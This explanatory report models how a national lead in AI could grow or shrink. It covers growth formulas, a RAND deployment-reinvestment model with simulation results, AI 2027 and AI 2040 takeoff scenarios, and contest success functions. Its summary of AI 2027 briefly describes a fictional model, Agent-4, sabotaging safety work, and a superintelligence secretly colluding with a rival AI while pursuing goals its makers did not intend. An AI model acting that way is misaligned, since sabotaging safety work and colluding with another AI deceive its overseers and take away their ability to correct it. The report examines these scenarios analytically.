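Latham-Proença assumes 18% growth, a figure taken from another model of full automation. If machines took over only half the tasks people now do, growth would reach 7.7%, and the ten-year delay would leave incomes at 57% of the no-delay level instead of 20%.

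By the same arithmetic, if every other country adopted AI ten years after the United States, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 62%. A two-year delay would raise it to only 31%, and the delay would have to be nearly seven years for the share to reach half. Other rich countries have high wages and good infrastructure, so their delay should be much shorter than Malawi's. The model therefore gives a better reason to expect rich countries and China to pull away from poor ones than to expect one country to outgrow all the others.

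Coefficient Giving describes several ways the gap could develop from there. It would last if growth stayed at 18% everywhere, and would keep widening if growth kept accelerating, as in Davidson's model. It would close if the AI boost faded, because the boost would fade in the leading countries first. It could also close while growth stayed high, if later growth came from ideas that poor countries could copy for free instead of from expensive machines.

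### Forecasts of slower growth

Most economists do not expect growth close to these rates. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), asked whether AI would make countries' economies diverge as the Industrial Revolution did. It didn't answer directly, but it listed estimates that AI would raise output by between about 1% and 45%, mostly over ten years. Even 45% over ten years is less than four percentage points of extra growth a year. The Council mostly did not analyze AI that could do every human task, but it cited a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson that such AI would make the economy grow by 45% a year, which would multiply output about 41-fold in ten years.

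The Council also describes the administration's plan to achieve "global dominance through technology exports". If Davidson is right about diffusion, exports would make the United States richer but make it harder for the United States to outgrow other countries.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ended in February 2026, found that 69 economists typically forecast American growth of about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. So they disagree with Davidson about AI's effect on growth as well as how soon it will arrive. Their reasons include the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades that businesses took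 to benefit from electricity and computers. If annual growth rose by one percentage point and the increase reached other countries ten years late, they would end up only about 10% behind.

Recent figures don't yet show one country pulling away. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Much of AI's boost came from spending on computers and data centres, which differs from the self-reinforcing growth in Davidson's model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects growth in 2027 of 2.4% in America and 3.3% worldwide, according to *经合组织预测AI热潮将驱动全球经济明年加速* (CFi.CN, 2026). At those rates, the American share of world output would fall slightly.

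## How deployment and reinvestment can make a lead grow

Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses a growth formula that assumes larger economies grow faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models what could cause this effect and when a head start would fade instead.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead, so that the income gap keeps widening and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could dominate anyone by force.

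The idea that growth can reinforce itself is older than AI. The economist Thirlwall recounts that Gunnar Myrdal wrote in 1957 about "circular and cumulative causation" in underdeveloped regions, and that Nicholas Kaldor described a similar process of regional growth in 1970. AI companies now describe their own business similarly. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) writes that better models bring OpenAI more usage, which helps it improve the models again. According to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, revenue also pays for the next round of computing power. Both sources describe the company's strategy but don't measure how strong these effects are. Rivals have the same feedback loops, so the lead grows only if the leader's loops widen the gap faster than diffusion closes it.

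### The gaps in the model

The model has two blocs, each a country or a group of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, the amount of AI deployed, the hardware that runs it, and other capital such as factories. Deployed AI adds directly to the workforce, so a bloc with nine AI workers per person, each as productive as a human, has ten times the labour it would have without them.

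Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and 16-fold after two.

Write Q, D and H for the gaps in quality, deployment and hardware. The first two equations are

dQ/dt = φ + λ₁ · Q + β · min(D, H)

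dD/dt = ξ + λ₂ · D + ρ · Q − τ · max(D − H, 0)

The symbols φ and ξ stand for the leader's head start, which widens the gaps for three months to two years and then fades. The self-feedback terms λ₁ and λ₂ set how each gap affects its own growth. They are negative if imitation or a saturated market tends to close the gap, and positive if the gap tends to widen itself. β measures how strongly wider deployment improves the leader's AI through experience, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages deployment.

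The remaining terms describe a hardware shortage. If the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, the leader can't run all the AI it wants to and learns only from what it can run. τ sets how strongly the shortage limits deployment.

### When a lead closes and when it grows

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Left alone, the quality gap closes at 0.14 a year, which halves it in about five years, and the deployment gap closes at 0.20 a year. A quality gap of Q supports a deployment gap of ρQ/0.20, or 5ρQ, because at that size the deployment that better AI adds equals the deployment advantage that the leader loses. Experience from this deployment adds 5βρQ a year to the quality gap, while imitation removes 0.14Q. The gap therefore grows if 5βρ is more than 0.14, or

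βρ > 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028

In general, both gaps close only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and βρ is less than λ₁ · λ₂. The table shows how the gaps change over time when the leader starts with AI that is twice as good as the follower's but no more widely deployed. The closing rates are the same, and capital adjusts immediately.

| β and ρ | Loop strength, βρ | Income ratio at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
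|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.167 each | 0.028 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 each | 0.09 | 2 | 15 | about 24,000 |

The ratio in the last row grows much faster than exponentially because its logarithm grows exponentially. No real economy could follow this path for long.

An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λ₁, which requires a feedback elasticity far enough above 1 to outweigh diffusion. If λ₁ is positive and λ₂ is negative, their product is negative, so βρ can't be below it and the lead always grows. But the table shows that a lead can also grow when λ₁ is negative, so an intelligence explosion is sufficient for divergence in this model but not necessary.

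As in the earlier models, speeding up every process equally doesn't change whether a lead shrinks or grows. But if β and ρ both doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 while the pace of imitation stayed the same, a lead that had been shrinking would start to grow.

### Hardware shortages

A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI, and so how much the leader learns from deployment. The shortage can also protect the leader, because the richer bloc can afford more of the scarce hardware.

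In the model, the hardware gap closes at its own rate, λ₃, but widens in proportion to the income gap, at a rate μ. While hardware is short and capital adjusts quickly, a lead that would otherwise close starts to grow if

βμ > λ₁ · (λ₃ + μ)

The effect of quality on deployment, ρ, no longer matters, because the leader already wants to deploy more AI than it can run. Suppose the quality gap again closes at 0.14 a year and the hardware gap at 0.20. For the lead to grow, β has to be above 0.42 if μ is 0.05, but only above 0.14 if μ is 0.1.

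For the leader in the last row of the table, with β at 0.3, a lasting shortage would make the lead slowly disappear if μ were 0.05. If μ were 0.1, the lead would still grow, but the logarithm of the ratio would take about 13 years to double instead of five.

A follower can therefore match the leader's models and still fall behind in income. In a blog summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, whose R1 model seemed to match the best American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. Efficient training narrows the gap in quality but doesn't give the follower more data centres.

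The value of μ is very uncertain. Sytsma uses a range from 0.003, roughly matching the share of world output now spent on cloud computing, to 0.1, matching a wartime effort of 10% of output. Treating a share of output as a value of μ is questionable. In the study's equation for ordinary capital, if blocs save the same share of income, the gap in their capital responds to the gap in their income at the depreciation rate, whatever that share is. If hardware behaved the same way and lost a fifth of its value every year, μ would be 0.2, twice the top of the range.

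### Slow investment

Capital accounts for 30% of income in the model. If the leader has a tenfold advantage in quality and deployment combined but no extra capital, its income is about five times the follower's. The ratio rises toward ten as the leader builds more factories and equipment. If capital wears out at 10% a year, the ratio takes about ten years to cover half the remaining distance to ten, measured on a log scale.

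When hardware is plentiful, this delay can't stop a lead from growing, because ordinary capital doesn't affect quality or deployment in the model. When hardware is scarce, slow investment also delays the income that would pay for more hardware, but the full stability conditions still reduce to the same threshold for βμ as before. Slow capital markets therefore give the follower more time but don't change whether the lead grows or shrinks.

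Investment could also move from the follower to the leader. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models two countries, and the richer one uses more robots from the start because its wages are higher. If capital can cross borders, it flows from the poorer country to the richer one, and the poorer country's output falls for a time.

### What 4,000 simulations found

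Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time simulating 20 years and drawing most parameters at random from wide ranges. Sytsma treats a 100-fold income gap as a sign of extreme dominance.

| Length of head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast capital | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

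To become 100 times as rich as a follower that starts out equal, a leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. Growth in ChatGDP's model levels off at 18% a year. At that rate, the leader would be only 27 times as rich as the follower after 20 years, even if the follower didn't grow at all.

Across all runs, 51% reached the 100-fold gap. In another 21%, the gaps tended to close. The other 28% counted as divergent, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30% richer. Mathematical instability is therefore a poor guide to whether a lead would matter within a few decades. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close.

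The 51% depends heavily on the ranges, so it is not a probability. λ₁ ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive and produce a growing lead by construction. These draws account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Roughly 78% of the draws with a positive λ₁ reached that gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative one. If λ₁ had only a one-in-five chance of being positive, the figure would be about 20%.

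The top of that range is also hard to justify. It starts from Eth and Davidson's work on AI software, which suggests a doubling of efficiency every six months, or a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. This gives

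0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

which the study rounds down to 0.5. But the calculation gives the speed at which the gap would widen, whereas λ₁ is the rate at which the widening compounds. At a λ₁ of 0.5, the logarithm of the quality ratio doubles every 17 months, so a twofold lead would become 256-fold in a little over four years.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that no data exist to narrow them. With the worked example's closing rates and plentiful hardware, 87% of randomly chosen pairs of β and ρ would exceed the threshold of 0.028.

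Only 82 runs reached a 100-fold gap with a negative λ₁. In 80 of them the main cause was reinvestment in scarce hardware, and in two it was the loop between quality and deployment. That loop seldom produces a gap that large by itself because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage first. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the blog summary, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap in these runs as about 14.5 years, compared with about ten years when λ₁ was positive. The fastest explosions took about three years.

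### Whether the follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and data centre construction. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

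| Policy at a fivefold income gap | Share of 100-fold gaps avoided, λ₁ positive | Share of 100-fold gaps avoided, λ₁ negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Starting strong denial earlier prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, while weaker denial became less effective the later it started. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the results support this more clearly for intelligence explosions than for leads built on reinvestment.

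The policies tested did poorly against explosions partly because they were small. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while the simulated values of λ₁ go up to 0.5, so in most of these runs strong denial could only slow the leader down.

The model's equations are linear as long as hardware stays either scarce or plentiful, so a policy strong enough to shrink a twofold lead would eventually shrink a 50-fold lead too. Starting late still matters because the leader may pass the 100-fold mark before the lead begins to shrink. A real follower might also find late action harder for reasons the model leaves out, such as having too little money left to pay for it.

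### How far the result depends on the simplifications

In the linear equations, the forces that close a gap grow only in proportion to its logarithm. Sytsma notes that if catch-up instead grew faster than that as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. For example, let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. If feedback widens G by 0.10G a year and catch-up narrows it by 0.02G² a year, the gap stops growing when G is 5, where the leader has about 148 times as much as the follower. If catch-up were twice as strong, the gap would stop growing at about 12 times.

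Nelson and Phelps's model of imitation includes this stronger kind of catch-up. Benhabib and Spiegel's evidence on countries suggests the opposite, since the followers furthest behind found copying hardest. If that also held for AI, the linear model would understate how far a distant follower could fall behind.

Perfect substitution of AI for labour also matters, because it lets a bloc keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work alongside them. Sytsma argues that imperfect substitution would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage, because extra AI still adds to output when AI already does most of the work. That holds if AI can replace people fairly easily. But if some essential tasks still needed people, both blocs would eventually have more AI than their workers could use, and a tenfold advantage in deployment would add almost nothing to the leader's income.

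## How takeoff scenarios turn months of lead into capability gaps

Scenario writers usually give the lead in months and the pace of research as a multiple of its normal speed. Multiplying the two can make the gap look enormous even when the lead is short. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes nine months to go from matching the best programmers to far surpassing people at everything. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

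### The race in *AI 2027*

The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main rival is a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain's models already make its algorithmic research 50% faster. Six months was a fair guess, since Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee put the real gap between the best Chinese and American models at "several months or more".

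By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. In February, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By August DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's AI now makes algorithmic research 25 times as fast as people could alone, and DeepCent's makes it ten times as fast, as OpenBrain's did in June. Without the theft, DeepCent might still have been six months behind, with AI like OpenBrain's in February and a threefold or fourfold speed-up. OpenBrain's speed-up would then have been about 7 times DeepCent's instead of 2.5 times.

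The theft briefly puts DeepCent almost level with OpenBrain, but DeepCent then falls behind again because it has half as much computing power. The scenario's figures are reasonably consistent on this point. If DeepCent drew level at the start of February and then made 40% to 50% as much algorithmic progress as OpenBrain, interpolating between OpenBrain's monthly figures would put DeepCent 1.6 to 2.1 months behind at the start of August.

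OpenBrain's American rivals do worse because they don't steal anything. In July they release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. Together, American companies other than OpenBrain have half of the world's AI computing power, more than twice OpenBrain's share. The rivals ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but they don't pool their chips or research.

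### What the multiplier measures

AI 2027 calls the speed-up the AI R&D progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI help. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run.

It leaves out growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress and doesn't speed up in the scenario. With a multiplier of m, total progress is therefore

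(m + 1)/2

times as fast as usual. For a multiplier of 10 this gives 5.5, which the authors round to 5.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assigns a multiplier to each of four milestones. A superhuman coder can do the programming work of the company's best engineer, but faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than the best human, and a superintelligence is vastly better at every mental task.

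The multipliers are much smaller than the gains on individual tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, but they put the overall multiplier at only 5 because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and decide what to try next. (The scenario itself uses a multiplier of 4 at this stage.) The later multipliers depend more on judgement, including AI researchers' answers to survey questions about hypothetical situations.

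The table shows what a two-month lead is worth if the multiplier stays constant for those two months.

| Stage in the scenario | Multiplier | Algorithmic progress in two months | Total progress in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| Superhuman coder, March 2027 | 5 | 10 months | 6 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
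| Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | 25 | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 2 months |
| September 2027 | 50 | 8 years 4 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, November 2027 | 250 | 42 years | 21 years |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | 2,000 | 333 years | 167 years |

These are years of work by human researchers at that stage, when the easy discoveries are gone, so they can't be converted into capability at today's rate. If people alone could double the efficiency of AI software every year, the eight years and four months in the September row would multiply efficiency by more than 300. If the remaining ideas were so hard to find that people needed ten years to double efficiency, the same lead would multiply it by only 1.8.

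Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by estimating how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next. Their median estimates are about 4 years from the coder to the researcher, 19 years from there to the superintelligent researcher, and 95 years from there to superintelligence. Suppose that, within each step, the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of human work. In two months, a leader would then get about a quarter of the way through the first step, 30% of the way through the second, or slightly past the end of the third. The multiplier is 50 times as high at the start of the third step as at the start of the first, but the lead, measured in steps, is only four or five times as large.

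The figure for the third step is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range is 2.4 to a million years of human work. If the step needed 950 years instead of 95, two months would cover only about 5% of it.

Progress might also reach a limit. In the scenario's example, the multiplier is 100 and the cost of training a given model has been halving every year. The cost would start to halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research reached its limits. The leader would reach those limits in 18 to 37 days. A follower two months behind would not have started its own speedup by then, so the leader would be 32 to 1,024 times as efficient. The follower would catch up two months after the leader reached the limits.

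### What the conversion assumes about the follower

A lead worth 50 months of research would take 50 months to close only if the follower had no AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August, so it makes about 33 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. People alone would need 33 months to repeat that work. DeepCent would need 3.3 months if its multiplier stayed at 10, and only two if its AI improved as OpenBrain's did. It would need less time if it could also copy some of the results.

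Multiplying a lead by the leader's speed therefore assumes that the lead is still two months long after the leader has sped up. The multiplier doesn't support this assumption, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing the leading project with AI help to the same project without it. DeepCent's delay comes from specific details of the story: OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, American agents catch the last Chinese spy in August, and tighter export controls limit DeepCent's supply of chips.

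AI 2027 says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. If DeepCent is two months behind in every case, then when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 25, DeepCent's would be about 21 in the slow version, 10 in the original and less than 3 in the fast version. But if DeepCent's delay were also five times longer in the slow version and five times shorter in the fast one, its multiplier would be 10 in all three, as the earlier rescaling argument implies.

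### Two endings

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that their newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety work. The scenario splits in October, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on how to respond. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and by November DeepCent is three months behind. OpenBrain has a superintelligent AI researcher by then, with a multiplier of 250 in the takeoff forecast. Its multiplier was 25 three months earlier, so a three-month lead puts it at about 10 times DeepCent's, up from 2.5 times in August.

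About half of this increase, in logarithmic terms, comes from the extra month of delay. If DeepCent had stayed two months behind, its multiplier would have been 50 and the ratio 5. To keep the ratio at 2.5, DeepCent would have had to cut its delay to about five weeks.

In early 2028 DeepCent's AI is slightly superhuman, and by the middle of the year OpenBrain's is far beyond the best people in every field. Even so, OpenBrain's AI secretly agrees to share power with its rival instead of trying to crush it. Both systems have goals that their makers didn't intend.

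In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, whose multiplier has reached 70, and replaces it with a more transparent system whose multiplier is only 20. DeepCent catches up by December, taking about two months to erase a two-month lead. One would expect this pace from a follower that can no longer steal or copy anything and has to repeat the work with its own AI.

In November, before DeepCent catches up, the US government makes the five largest trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has 50% of the world's total and DeepCent has 10%. By February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. The ratio is only 1.33, even though OpenBrain has five times the computing power and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The lead might have grown further, but the two countries agree to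 a treaty in July.

### What the authors changed later

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts that coding will be fully automated three to five years later than the project's earlier model did, mostly because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point.

In an August 2026 interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland explained the main error in the earlier model of when superhuman coding would arrive. The model treated AI that doubles research productivity as if it would double the pace of software progress from then on. But as researchers use up the easier ideas, each doubling of productivity yields less progress. Lifland says the takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because it compared AI with human researchers facing the same remaining problems.

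The new model estimates two quantities that decide whether AI research can accelerate without more chips. Suppose better software helps AI choose better experiments. Let M be the number of tenfold increases in research effort that come from each tenfold increase in software efficiency. Let β be the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to produce that increase in efficiency. Software progress accelerates if M is greater than β. In terms of the feedback elasticity used earlier,

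e = 1 + M − β

so this is the same condition as e being above 1, at which a leader pulls away from an equally resourced follower unless copying makes up the difference.

The model doesn't calculate that difference, because it simulates only one AI project. Users can change that project's chip supply or how quickly its AI learns to choose experiments, but they can't add a rival that copies it. The team therefore uses its models to forecast how fast a leader might progress, and describes the followers in its scenarios.

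The team now also forecasts a longer takeoff, partly because it measures from a weaker AI than the superhuman coder. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within a year, and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits, such as AI that designs and builds better chips. In the later interview, Lifland gave a median of two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. A two-month delay is 22% of the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027*, 8% of a two-year takeoff and less than 2% of a ten-year one.

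Lifland also now thinks a close race among several companies is more likely. The team had assumed that a single company would lead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024. Its rivals were closer by the time the scenario came out, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting most of the story. Lifland says they could have predicted a closer race if they had foreseen that computing power would be spread among several companies, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more of it.

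Even a close race might not stay close. Lifland suspects that small leads become more valuable as AI approaches very high capability, and he considers two months a very wide margin in a fast takeoff. For example, a leader could buy chips from its rivals, because the chips would be worth more to a company with better AI. If a chip produced 25 units of research for the leader and 10 for the follower, both would gain from a sale at any price in between. Such sales would move computing power from the follower to the leader as the gap widened. But a follower that still hoped to win would have good reason to refuse.

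The government could have a similar effect by favouring one company. Lifland thinks a company whose AI the government relied on could probably crush competitors whose AI was nearly as good. He is unsure how strong either effect would be.

### A plan to keep rivals close

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the same team in July 2026, describes what they think governments should do. In their default forecast, superintelligence arrives in 2030. Under their recommended plan, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Larsen, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

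Plan A is a proposed deal that would slow the leader and help the followers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions and make developers publish the architectures and training methods used in their largest data centres. Several companies in several countries could then reach similar capability. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it, so that neither could use it to pull ahead.

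In Nelson and Phelps's model, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's settles at 1 plus frontier growth divided by the catch-up rate, so both changes reduce the relative lead. As an invented example, suppose the frontier would otherwise grow at 300% a year, with followers closing the gap at a rate of 100% a year. The leader would settle at four times the follower's capability. If a deal cut frontier growth to 30% and published research doubled the catch-up rate, the ratio would settle at 1.15. A plan of this kind can therefore bring rivals close without stopping the leader.

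In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that fear of a common danger doesn't settle who should keep the lead. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman considers those concessions the plan's main political weakness. An American government that believed a few months' lead could become overwhelming would be giving up a great deal by agreeing to them.

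The scenario also outlines alternatives, which Timewell lists as sabotaging China, racing at full speed, stopping indefinitely, and using part of the American lead to work on safety. The time available for the last option depends on how the follower makes progress. In the AI Futures Project figures that Gan used, described earlier, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, which implies that the follower gets most of its progress by copying.

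In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent catches up in about as much time as it was originally behind. The same team's scenarios therefore contain two very different followers, and a leader that paused would lose much more of its lead to DeepCent than to the other.

### Longer leads and rivals that catch up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, an average multiplier of at least 10. He also thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive in war. With a lead that long, the leader would finish its burst of progress by the time the follower started its own, as in Bostrom's argument. *AI 2027* reaches a large gap with a lead of only two or three months because its multipliers climb into the hundreds.

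Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the weights of an automated researcher and immediately begin its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. The theft in *AI 2027* closes less of the gap, because DeepCent gets the weights before AI can do most of the research and then lacks the chips to keep up.

In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, China catches up and may overtake. American computing power makes this possible, so the follower benefits from better access to chips as well as from any ideas it copies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and uses the scenario to argue that America shouldn't help them catch up. But the mechanism is plausible under *AI 2027*'s assumptions, since a shortage of chips is the main reason DeepCent falls behind again after the theft.

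| Scenario or model | Lead | Speed-up | Diffusion | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | One to three years could be decisive | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Theft of weights could erase the lead | Possibly decisive in war |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Six months in 2026, two in August 2027, three in November | Multiplier of 25 in August, 250 in November | One theft of weights, then very little | Ratio of multipliers rises from 2.5 to about 10 |
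| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two months, lost by December 2027 | OpenBrain drops from 70 to 20, then reaches 200 | Very little | Level in December, ratio of 1.33 in February 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | None, because it has no follower | Depends on the settings, with a 26% chance of a takeoff under a year using Lifland's | None | Not calculated |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Shrinks by agreement | Rapid explosions prohibited, superintelligence in 2040 | Developers publish their training methods | Several companies at similar capability |
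| Anthropic's scenario of Chinese catch-up | America starts ahead | Not specified | American computing power helps China | China level or ahead by 2028 |

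## Whether a decisive lead is a ratio, a difference or a stretch of time

Who would win a conflict depends on both the size of the lead, such as a tenfold advantage in research speed or a three-month head start, and how strength affects the chance of winning. Economists describe the second factor with contest success functions, formulas that convert two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning or its share of a prize, such as a market.

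### Two formulas for a contest

Write A for the leader's strength and F for the follower's. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying, the leader's chance of winning is

A^m / (A^m + F^m)

where m sets how reliably the stronger side wins. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the difference form as an alternative:

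1 / (1 + exp(−k · (A − F)))

Here k sets how much each extra unit of advantage counts.

| Leader's strength | Follower's strength | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 19 | 51% | 53% | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

If both sides become ten times as strong, the leader's chance of winning stays at 67% in the ratio form with m = 1 but rises from 73% to near certainty in the difference form. A takeoff that leaves the relative lead unchanged could therefore still be decisive.

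*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) identifies the assumptions behind the ratio and difference forms. Both assume that a contest between two sides doesn't depend on the strength of any third party. The ratio form also requires that the odds stay the same when both strengths are multiplied by the same number, while the difference form requires that they stay the same when the same amount is added to both. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes formulas that mix the two requirements, so a real contest could fall between the two forms.

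The distinction matters when developers share discoveries. If published research adds 10 units to each side's strength, strengths of 2 and 1 become 12 and 11. The leader's chance of winning then falls from 67% to 52% in the ratio form with m = 1, but stays at 73% in the difference form.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that the difference form can arise when luck adds to or subtracts from each side's strength, and the ratio form when luck multiplies it. A storm that sinks about ten ships from a fleet of any size is additive luck, while one that sinks about a tenth of the fleet is multiplicative. Larger forces usually lose more to bad luck, which favours the ratio form for military strength. The difference form also gives implausible results after a lot of growth. If strengths of 20 and 19 both grew a hundredfold, it would make the leader certain to win with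 an advantage of only 5%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as strength. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contest Functions* that taking logarithms turns the ratio form into the difference form. The Epoch Capabilities Index roughly tracks the logarithm of training compute, so a contest that depended on the difference in index points would depend on the ratio of compute. A nine-point lead would be worth about the same at any level of the index and correspond to roughly four times the compute.

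In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for armed conflict, so the values of m and k in these examples are illustrative.

### Giving up, defending and drawing

In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything if its rival commits anything, so it is always better off putting up some resistance. In the difference form, a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of winning, so it may be better off giving up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side commits about 66 and the second commits nothing, yet the second still has a 6.7% chance of winning.

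Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to apply on an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons keep working. He thinks the difference form fits better where the losers can hide, information is poor and the winners get tired. Under the difference form, a follower with hidden data centres or weapons might keep something even after a heavy defeat.

A defender may also need less strength than an attacker. If each unit of the defender's strength counts three times as much as a unit of the attacker's, an attacker with twice the defender's strength has a 40% chance of winning in the ratio form with m = 1, and needs three times the defender's strength for even odds.

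Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that allows for draws by adding a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 1 and strengths of 2 and 1, the leader wins 50% of the time, the follower wins 25%, and 25% of contests are draws. At strengths of 20 and 10, the figures are 65%, 32% and 3%. A decisive outcome is therefore more likely when both sides grow tenfold, even though the ratio of their strengths is still 2.

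### When numbers count for more than quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a law of combat in *Aircraft in Warfare*. He assumed that every soldier with a modern long-range weapon hits enemies at a steady rate, so a side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Write N₁ and N₂ for the two sides' numbers and q₁ and q₂ for the quality of their units. Then

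dN₁/dt = −q₂ · N₂ and dN₂/dt = −q₁ · N₁

Multiplying the first equation by q₁ · N₁ and the second by q₂ · N₂ makes their right-hand sides equal, so q₁ · N₁² − q₂ · N₂² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger value of quality times the square of numbers wins.

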